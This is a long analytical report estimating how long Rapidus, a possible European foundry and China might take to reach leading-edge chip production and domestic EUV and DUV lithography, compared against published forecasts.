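IBM licensed Rapidus a working transistor and the steps for making it. IBM had been publishing research on this kind of transistor since at least 2017, so the licence probably saved Rapidus four years or more of laboratory work. Rapidus made its own first transistors two years and seven months after signing.

The licence has shortened the rest of the work less. TSMC began research on its 2 nm process in 2019 and started volume production in late 2025, about six years later. Rapidus originally allowed itself five years from the licence to production. Its AI chips are now due in the year to March 2029 at the earliest, about six years after the licence. If Rapidus is not delayed again, the licence will have let a beginner move at roughly the industry leader's pace.

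IBM cannot tell Rapidus how to make 2 nm chips in volume because it has never done so. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* described the 2 nm devices as "still in their early stage" and said the two companies would make them ready for production together. IBM also no longer has chip factories. In 2015, it paid GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, $1.5 billion to take them.

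A licensed process can reach production faster under better conditions, as it did at GlobalFoundries. In 2014 the company gave up on its own 14 nm process and licensed Samsung's. AMD was selling processors made with it by the middle of 2016, about two years later. Unlike Rapidus, GlobalFoundries already had a modern fab with experienced staff, and its licensor was bringing the same process into production and could pass on solutions as it found them.

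### TSMC's new plants abroad

TSMC's foreign fabs give a lower bound, because the company takes a process that already works and sends engineers who have run it.

| Fab | Announced | Volume production | Years | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | May 2020 | End of 2024 | 4.5 | 4 nm |
| Arizona, second | December 2022 | Planned for the second half of 2027 | About 5 | 3 nm |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first | October 2021 | December 2024 | 3 | 12 to 28 nm |
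| Dresden, Germany | August 2023 | Planned for the end of 2027 | Over 4 | 12 to 28 nm |

The first Arizona fab met its original 2024 target, although TSMC had warned in 2023 that a shortage of skilled workers to install the tools would delay production until 2025. Once the fab was running, TSMC said its yields were comparable to those in Taiwan. The four and a half years therefore went mostly to planning, permits, construction and installation, and little to learning the process.

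TSMC's first Kumamoto fab was faster, but it makes older chips that need fewer steps and no EUV. TSMC has started building a second fab there, which Tom's Hardware expects to make 3 nm chips from around 2028. TSMC could therefore be making 3 nm chips in Japan at about the same time as Rapidus makes its first 2 nm chips, with far less technical risk.

A country that invites TSMC gets a process already several years old when the fab opens. TSMC's 4 nm process is a version of the 5 nm process it introduced in Taiwan in 2020, and its 3 nm process will reach Arizona nearly five years after Taiwan. Taiwan's government also wants the newest processes to stay in Taiwan. Inviting TSMC is therefore a good way to reach the fourth finishing line, volume production at a fixed node, but the host country will not match the leading edge this way.

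### GlobalFoundries, Intel and Samsung

Experienced chipmakers have also fallen behind even though they could buy ASML's machines. GlobalFoundries stopped work on 7 nm in August 2018, when it was close to starting production and had already brought in EUV equipment. It said the reason was financial. To compete with TSMC, it would have had to spend billions on capacity and then do the same at 5 nm, and few of its customers needed such advanced chips. AMD, the most important customer that did need them, moved its 7 nm products to TSMC. IBM, which had been relying on GlobalFoundries to make its processors, had to go to Samsung.

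Intel had money and a guaranteed customer in its own processor business, but it struggled with yield. After the long delay to its 10 nm process, it announced in 2020 that its next process, the first to use EUV, was a year behind because of a defect in the process. Production on it began in 2023. In August 2025, Reuters reported that only about 10% of the new laptop chips Intel made on 18A, its first process with gate-all-around transistors, met specifications, up from 5% at the end of 2024. Intel said that yields always start low and then improve, and it began selling the chips a few months later. Intel had more than fifty years of experience and was still at about 10% months before launch, so it is hard to believe that Rapidus will have a good yield in its first year.

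Samsung was the first to put gate-all-around transistors into production, at 3 nm in June 2022, more than three years before TSMC. It gained little from this early start because yields were reportedly poor and few outside customers used the process. heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* calls that generation "little-used". Samsung has since pushed back its 1.4 nm process.

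Samsung announced its new fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production there in the second half of 2024. But it had no major customer for the fab and put off equipment deliveries. Tesla became that customer in July 2025, when it signed a contract worth $16.5 billion.

Tesla may become an entrant. In November 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would probably have to build a giant fab, the Terafab, starting at 100,000 wafers a month, four times Rapidus's target. Musk's companies could use the chips themselves, so finding customers would be much less of a problem, but they have never run a chip factory. If they had a finished process from an established chipmaker, and took as long to get from announcement to volume production as TSMC's first Arizona fab did, they would reach volume production around the middle of 2030.

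### Why Europe has no leading-edge foundry

Europe has the suppliers that Rapidus has to import from, including ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf. It also has imec in Belgium, which tests new processes on its own pilot line. But European fabs get little benefit from having ASML nearby, since it sells the same machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Imec, like IBM's laboratory in Albany, develops processes but doesn't manufacture chips in volume. Imec's research is also open to foreign partners, including Rapidus, which joined its core programme in 2023.

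The main reason is a lack of customers. Europe's largest chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, sell mostly to carmakers and industrial companies. The chips these customers buy have to survive heat and high voltages for many years and rarely need the smallest transistors. The customers that pay for each new node make phones, computers and AI chips, and most of them are American or Asian. From the 2000s on, the European companies found it cheaper to order their few advanced chips from TSMC than to build their own fabs.

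The Dresden joint venture reflects this demand. TSMC owns 70%, and Infineon, NXP and the car-parts maker Bosch own 10% each. The fab should eventually make 40,000 wafers a month on 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm processes. TSMC introduced even the most advanced of these in the mid-2010s.

Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg would have been Europe's entry to the leading edge. Intel announced it in March 2022 and hoped to start production in 2027. The German government later promised nearly €10 billion, about a third of the €30 billion cost. Intel suspended the project in September 2024, when it was losing money heavily, and cancelled it in July 2025. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much before it had enough demand, a problem the subsidy could not solve.

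Intel does make chips with EUV in Europe, at a fab in Leixlip, Ireland. Volume production started there in September 2023, again more than four years after Intel began building the fab in 2019. The fab mainly makes Intel's own processors, on a process older than 18A.

The European Union's first Chips Act, which became law in 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, found that Europe was very unlikely to reach that target. The European Commission itself forecast a rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The auditors also noted that the Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion the act was supposed to mobilise. Most of the rest had to come from member states and companies, so one company's decision, like Intel's in Magdeburg, could undo a large part of the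 plan.

All 27 EU member states called for a second Chips Act in September 2025. The first took nineteen months to go from proposal to law, and companies couldn't count on its subsidy rules until then. A second act could speed up permits or concentrate money on one large fab, but construction and installation would still take about four years, judging by the fabs in Arizona and Leixlip.

### How long a European 2 nm fab would take

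The estimates below cover the time from a firm, funded decision to volume production at 2 nm. They are judgements based on a handful of cases.

| Route | Closest cases | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting TSMC | Arizona, Dresden | 4.5 to 6 |
| Licensing a process | Rapidus, GlobalFoundries at 14 nm | 6 to 8 |
| Developing a process alone | TSMC from 28 to 2 nm, SMIC from 28 to 7 nm | 10 to 15 |

If TSMC accepted a 2027 invitation to build a fab and Taiwan allowed it, 2 nm production would follow in 2031, or in 2033 at the latest. By then, TSMC would already be making chips at least one node more advanced in Taiwan.

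How much a licence would help a European company depends heavily on the partner. Intel and Samsung both run gate-all-around processes in production, so either could teach the company things that IBM could not teach Rapidus. If the company also started with an experienced fab team, as GlobalFoundries did in 2014, it might finish in about the time TSMC needs to build a new plant. But Intel and Samsung are still improving their own yields and may not want to spare the engineers. A new company with a research licence would be in Rapidus's position, and Rapidus will have taken at least six years to reach volume production of AI chips.

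Developing a process alone would take much longer. TSMC took about fourteen years to get from 28 nm to 2 nm. A European company could move faster because it would know which transistor designs and materials had worked, and it could buy tools that TSMC had helped refine. Five generations at a year and a half each would take seven and a half years, and building the fab and reaching steady output would add two or three. SMIC got from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years under Liang Mong Song. A European company could try to recruit engineers with his kind of experience, but it would have to outbid TSMC, Samsung and Intel for them, and then find enough customers to keep them busy.

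## The published forecasts and how they are calculated

The best-known forecasts are about China, which has to build its own EUV scanners, while Japan and Europe can buy them. The forecast dates for Chinese EUV range from 2027 to 2044. Much of the disagreement arises because some forecasters mean one working machine and others mean fabs using dozens of them to make chips for sale.

### What the forecasters are predicting

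Beijing's 2028 target for the Shenzhen prototype and the project insiders' date of 2030 both refer to the third finishing line, making some working chips. Among later reports, StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* follows Reuters in describing the goal as working chips made on the prototype, but New Kerala instead gives 2028 as the start of mass production.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave the most quoted estimate to the Dutch newspaper NRC in 2024. He said that because of the export ban, "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He was describing how far the ban would hold back Chinese chipmakers, but the article then uses the same figure for a different claim, that China would need 10 to 15 years, at best, to develop its own EUV machines and suppliers.

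Fouquet repeated the 10-to-15-year range in an early 2025 interview, covered in DIGITIMES's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*, and again in November 2026, according to 凤凰网. If the range were the time left to catch up, counted from 2024, it would have fallen to 8 to 13 years by then. A lag can stay the same as long as both sides advance at the same speed.

*Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Zeiss put China's EUV gap at about 15 years. This could mean that China is where ASML was in 2011, in which case it would reach 5 nm production nine years from now, in 2035, at ASML's pace. It could also mean that China needs 15 years to reach today's level, which would be in 2041. Both Zeiss and ASML have a commercial interest in seeming hard to copy.

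Analysts at the bank UBS tried to estimate China's progress from its patents on light sources and lasers. Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, who led the work, concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. UBS doubts that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, or by 2036. TNW's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, shortens that period to one ending in 2030. Patents can overstate or understate progress, because companies can patent a laser they have not built and a secret project has reason to file few patents. Laser patents also don't cover China's mirrors, which Reuters' sources considered the prototype's main weakness.

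In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China would have working EUV tools by 2030 but would not yet be able to make many of them. It would still have to get through what he called "production hell", which took ASML another five to seven years.

Two websites that pool many people's predictions have also hosted questions about Chinese EUV. In late 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce machines that could expose at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030, not counting research or demonstration machines. The forecasters gave this a 45% chance. By the rough formula for ASML's 2018 scanner, 90 wafers an hour would take a light source of about 114 W, more than seven times the output of Langdao Silex's prototype.

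Forecasters on Metaculus are more optimistic. In June 2026, those who answered *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV* gave an 87% chance that this would happen before 2033. The median answer to *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was May 2027, but that question is much looser, and a single prototype might satisfy it.

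| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, domestic equipment | June 2026 | China makes EUV equipment | May 2027 (median) |
| Beijing's target | Reported in December 2025 | The prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| Project insiders | December 2025 | The prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Patel | March 2026 | A few working EUV tools | 2030 |
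| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2024 | Machines that expose 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, volume production | June 2026 | A Chinese fab uses EUV in volume | 87% before 2033 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | April 2026 | A machine for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| UBS | September 2026 | A viable EUV machine | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | EUV at commercial scale, for 5 nm and below | 2037 to 2044 |
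| Fouquet | 2024 to 2026 | Chinese chipmakers' lag | 10 to 15 years |
| Head of Zeiss | September 2026 | China's EUV gap | About 15 years |

Several of these dates can be compared by adding Patel's five to seven years of production hell. Adding those years to 2030 gives volume production in 2035 to 2037, and adding them to Beijing's 2028 gives 2033 to 2035. Both results are probably too early, because ASML took nine years to get from its first pre-production scanner to the first phones with EUV-made chips. Adding nine years to 2030 gives 2039. The project's insiders, Patel, Ahn, UBS and AI Futures Project seem to disagree by a decade or more, but they therefore expect volume production at fairly similar times, in the second half of the 2030s or later.

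The 87% on Metaculus is a real disagreement, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The question's title does not require the fab to use a Chinese machine, so imports from ASML might count if the export ban ended. Forecasts from September 2025 fit this reading, with a 90% chance given to a Chinese fab using EUV in volume but only 80% to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). However, only a few dozen people answered each question, and the second figure had risen to 90% by June 2026, so the difference may mean little.

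Metaculus forecasters also gave a 75% chance of a Chinese process at 3 nm or below by 2030, and a 44% chance of one at 2 nm or below. But they gave a 21% chance of a Chinese process with more than 150 million transistors per mm² by 2027, while TSMC's N3P has 224 million per mm². A foundry could reach "3 nm" sooner by giving that name to a less dense process, so forecasts about nodes are hard to interpret unless they specify a density.

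### AI Futures Project's calculation

AI Futures Project published its full calculation. It forecasts when Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV scanners for 5 nm and below will each be in large-scale commercial use. It uses two methods for each forecast. The first takes the time the world's chip industry needed to develop the technology and adds it to the year China started. The second matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time it took to get from that machine to the technology being forecast.

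| Goal and method | Earlier development | Years | Chinese start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry | American consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | 2015, Made in China 2025 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | The same | 23 | 2021, Huawei's move into chip equipment | 2044 |
| EUV, machine | Demonstration tool of 2008 to 2020 | 12 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, machine | Demonstration tool of 2006 to 2020 | 14 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |
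| Immersion, industry | First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry | ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to 2018 | 27 | 2011, SMEE's first KrF scanner | 2038 |
| Immersion, machine | ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
| Immersion, machine | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |

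The midpoint of each range serves as the median. For EUV, the median is 2041 by the first method and 2038 by the second, and for immersion it is about 2035 by both. AI Futures Project calls these dates base rates, meaning forecasts based on how long comparable efforts took in the past, and expects other evidence to shift them.

### How much depends on the starting year

The immersion range looks narrow partly because AI Futures Project added the longer duration to the earlier start (2002 plus 30 years is 2032) and the shorter duration to the later start (2011 plus 27 years is 2038). The opposite pairing gives 2029 and 2041, which doubles the range from six years to twelve.

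The 2029 date is easy to reject because it treats SMEE's founding as equivalent to ASML's first shipment of a KrF scanner, which leaves out all the work a company does before it can ship anything. The 2041 date is more defensible, since SMEE discontinued its KrF scanner for lack of interest and so in 2011 may have been closer to the research tool of 1988 than to the product ASML sold in 1991. But SMEE is no longer a good proxy for China as a whole, because Yuliangsheng had an immersion scanner on test at SMIC about three years after Yuliangsheng was founded. The machine-matching method accounts for that progress, so its range of 2033 to 2036 is more useful.

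For EUV, the starting year matters even more. The 23 years end in 2031 if counted from 2008, when the Chinese state made EUV a research task, and in 2042 if counted from 2019, when the recruitment drive behind the Shenzhen prototype began.

Adding a fixed 23 years also does not account for China's progress by 2025. AI Futures Project considers the Shenzhen prototype equivalent to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, which came 9 to 11 years after 1997. If China started in 2019, it did 9 to 11 years' worth of work in six years. At that pace, it would do the remaining 12 to 14 years' worth in about 7 to 9. The last column below shows the same calculation for each starting year.

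| Chinese start | Adding 23 years | Continuing at China's pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2031 | 2044 to 2051 |
| 2015 | 2038 | 2036 to 2041 |
| 2019 | 2042 | 2032 to 2034 |
| 2021 | 2044 | 2029 to 2031 |

An earlier starting year gives an earlier date in the middle column but a later one in the last column, where it implies that China has progressed more slowly. The two columns agree only for a 2015 start, which implies that China has matched the industry's pace. A forecaster could defend almost any date from 2029 to 2051 by choosing a starting year and a method, so the starting year deserves little weight. The faster paces are also unlikely to last, because China got through the early stages using published research and second-hand parts, which will help much less with volume production.

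Matching the prototype to an earlier ASML machine avoids this problem but requires judging a machine that few outsiders have seen. If the prototype has not exposed a wafer, it may be closer to the machine ASML built in 2001. ASML's customers reached 5 nm production 19 years after that, which would mean 2044, counting from 2025. UBS's comparison with 2004 gives 2042, counting from 2026. Both estimates are later than AI Futures Project's 2037 to 2039, and they would be too late if the secret project has made progress that Reuters' sources did not reveal.

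### What one success can show

ASML is the only company that has brought EUV scanners into volume production. Nikon and Canon also built EUV machines but gave up. A forecaster who adds the time ASML took to a Chinese starting date is therefore estimating how long China would take if it succeeded.

Suppose China has a 70% chance of ever getting EUV into volume production and, if it succeeds, the most likely date is 2038, with a standard deviation of five years. The chance that it succeeds by 2038 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and doesn't reach 50% until about 2041. If the overall chance of success were below 50%, there would be no year by which China was more likely than not to have succeeded.

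The chance of failure is hard to estimate from so few cases. Nikon probably stopped developing EUV for economic reasons, which should matter less to Beijing. But sustained funding does not guarantee success. Canon funded nanoimprint for two decades without getting it into volume production of processors.

ASML may also have taken unusually long, because its customers could keep shrinking chips with immersion scanners and did not urgently need EUV for much of the period, whereas China needs it now. But ASML had Zeiss's mirrors and billions of dollars from its best customers, which may have made it unusually fast. Because there is only one case, nobody can calculate how much the time would vary if others tried.

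ASML's early planning gives some idea of how wrong insiders can be. In 1997 Benschop expected EUV to reach volume production in nine years, but it took 22, or 2.4 times as long. The insiders' date of 2030 for working chips allowed about five years from the completion of the Shenzhen prototype. If that also took 2.4 times as long, the prototype would not make working chips until 2037. This is probably too pessimistic, because Benschop was forecasting an unproven technology and the Shenzhen team is copying one that works.

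### Reasons to expect an earlier or later date

AI Futures Project describes what could speed China up or slow it down but does not estimate the effects in years. One clear advantage is knowing what worked for ASML. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* points out that China, unlike ASML before 2010, knows that EUV works on a commercial scale. However, a forecaster who counts 12 to 14 years from the demonstration tools has already included some of this advantage. ASML's developers had chosen tin over xenon by 2006, so the forecaster should not subtract time for avoiding xenon. The count does include the later work on the seed laser and the pre-pulse, and knowing how ASML solved those problems could save perhaps two or three years.

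Staff recruited from ASML bring knowledge that the company never published. ASML can do little about this, since privacy laws limit how it can track people who leave, and contracts are hard to enforce once those people are in China.

Espionage could fill some of the gaps. According to AI Futures Project, China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and a former ASML employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML thought the theft was unlikely to materially affect its business. ASML wrote in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent. But documents can only help so much, as CXMT started with 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's files and is still four to five years behind in process technology.

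State money makes it less likely that China will stop halfway. The third phase of the Big Fund, the main national fund for chips, has $48 billion to invest and includes lithography among its targets. Chinese suppliers can rely on the state's commitment, whereas ASML's suppliers each needed a business case before they would develop a part. The Chinese suppliers' customers are also spending more. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China's spending on wafer-fab equipment will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028.

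Chinese chipmakers could want 100 or more EUV machines a year, which would exceed ASML's own output of 44 in 2025 and an expected total of about 65 in 2026, according to 凤凰网. Such a large guaranteed market would justify building mirror and laser factories early. But China would also need to make more machines, because a few dozen would fall far short of demand.

China's weaker suppliers are the main reason to expect a later date. Zeiss and Trumpf led the world in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of universities and state institutes. TrendForce (2025) argues that the supply chain and the data ASML has gathered from high-volume fabs over three decades are bigger barriers than the machine itself.

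Chinese fabs also have less to offer a toolmaker. TSMC is thirteen years older than SMIC, and its 2025 revenue of $122 billion was about fifteen times what SMIC earned in 2024. A fab with a low yield has fewer good wafers for testing a scanner. Export controls on etching, deposition and measurement tools could make testing harder still, because SMIC cannot easily test an EUV scanner under 5 nm conditions if it cannot run the other steps of a 5 nm process reliably.

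A scanner needs all its parts, so an advantage in one part may not offset a disadvantage in another. If former ASML engineers cut the work on the light source from 12 years to 8 but the mirrors take 14, the scanner still takes 14. A saving helps only if it shortens the slowest part, but a delay in any part can hold up the whole scanner. China needs the most help with the mirrors, and the recruits from ASML can probably help less with those than with any other part.

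### How far AI could speed up the work

AI could bring the date forward by more than any of these advantages, but its effect is the hardest to estimate. AI Futures Project calls it a large source of uncertainty. China will have much better AI than ASML had in the 2010s, and AI is well suited to some parts of the work.

Software is the clearest example. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents such as Claude Code can already help write. Software also processes the scanner's measurements and handles computational lithography, the calculations that adjust a mask's pattern so it prints correctly. Engineers can do most of this work without a cleanroom. Better simulations could also let them reject a poor design for a mirror mount or a laser pulse without building it, although they need measurements from real hardware to check the simulations.

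How much time this saves depends on how much of the schedule it affects:

new time = old time × (1 − f + f / s)

Here f is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster it makes that part. Suppose that software and simulation account for 30% of the 12 to 14 years and that AI makes them ten times faster. The total falls to between 8.8 and 10.2 years, which moves the start of volume production from 2037–2039 to about 2034–2035. Making the same work a hundred times faster would save only a few more months. If AI could make 60% of the schedule ten times faster, the total would fall to about six years, and volume production could begin in about 2031. Both shares are guesses, and the result depends far more on them than on whether AI makes the work ten or a hundred times faster.

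Much of the remaining work takes a fixed amount of physical time. Engineers have to fire the source for five weeks to show that a collector lasts 150 billion pulses. A fab may wait up to three months to see how a change to an early step affects finished chips. Zeiss needs a year to build the optical system for one of ASML's newest machines.

AI could reduce the number of attempts a fab needs to reach a good yield, though it cannot make a wafer pass through the fab much faster. If a fab needs 24 rounds of changes and each takes three months, the work takes six years. If AI found the causes of faults more quickly and the fab needed only 12 rounds, the work would take three years. AI could therefore help process development at SMIC or Rapidus as much as it could help scanner development, and Rapidus already collects separate data on every wafer. Automated laboratories could also run more experiments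 at once, though a project with one or two working scanners would soon run out of machine time.

ASML and TSMC can also use AI, which makes the fifth finishing line harder to reach because they would move faster too. It does not affect the fourth, volume production at a fixed node. Patel adds that Chinese AI laboratories are not expanding their computing capacity nearly as fast as American ones, so China may have less AI to use on the problem.

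AI should affect the later forecasts more. A Chinese EUV industry due in 2044 at ASML's pace would have 18 years of improving AI to help it, compared with four years for one due in 2030. The latest base-rate dates are therefore less believable than they would be without AI, provided that China still has the suppliers and fabs to test what AI proposes.

### The immersion scanners of July 2026

Aishengna's production of immersion scanners became public a month after AI Futures Project published its forecast. The first machines are 28 nm-class and meant for tests. The forecast's mid-2030s date could still be right, because it is for commercial-scale use of scanners that can make 7 nm chips.

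Early reports were cautious about this. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". According to 中财网's *中国企业启动国产浸没式DUV光刻机量产* (2026), the machines need further testing and still fall short of ASML's, but they could become an important alternative if China lost its foreign supply. Investors were more alarmed, and ASML's shares fell by more than 8% at one point.

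Other forecasts for immersion scanners are earlier mainly because their conditions are easier to meet. UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus's *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023) gave an 80% chance that this would happen somewhere before 2028. Use in a fab making 28 nm chips would be enough. In late 2024, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) was about machines that could expose at least 140 wafers an hour.

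| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Late 2024 | Machines that expose 140 wafers an hour | 37% before 2026 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Use in volume production anywhere | 80% before 2028 |
| TrendForce, citing UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production of the machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| Patel | March 2026 | DUV tools made entirely in China | 2030 |
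| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Commercial-scale use of machines capable of 7 nm | 2032 to 2038 |

No public evidence shows that a Chinese machine met RAND's condition by the end of 2025, when Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three scanners for testing. The other dates, including AI Futures Project's, could all be right, because Chinese companies could make dozens of 28 nm-class scanners a year by 2030 and still need several more years to make one good enough for 7 nm.

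Patel said China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030. He was less confident about the number and called his estimate of about 100 DUV tools a year "a shot in the dark". Aishengna plans to make about 20 immersion scanners in 2027, so it would have to increase output about 70% a year to reach 100 by 2030. Patel's figure probably also includes simpler DUV tools, which would make 100 easier to reach.

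The July news justifies a small change to the forecast. AI Futures Project already knew that SMIC was testing a 28 nm-class scanner and that Yuliangsheng hoped to start mass production in 2027. Low-volume production began about a year before that target. If a Chinese scanner made in 2026, instead of 2027, matches ASML's NXT:1950i of about 2009, ASML's history implies a 7 nm-capable scanner in 2032 and 7 nm production in 2035, each a year earlier than previously forecast.

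More announcements of new machines would be weak evidence for a larger change. AI Futures Project recommends watching how many domestic scanners Chinese chipmakers put into production. The forecast would clearly be too late if SMIC were printing the critical layers of 7 nm chips in volume on dozens of Chinese scanners by 2030.
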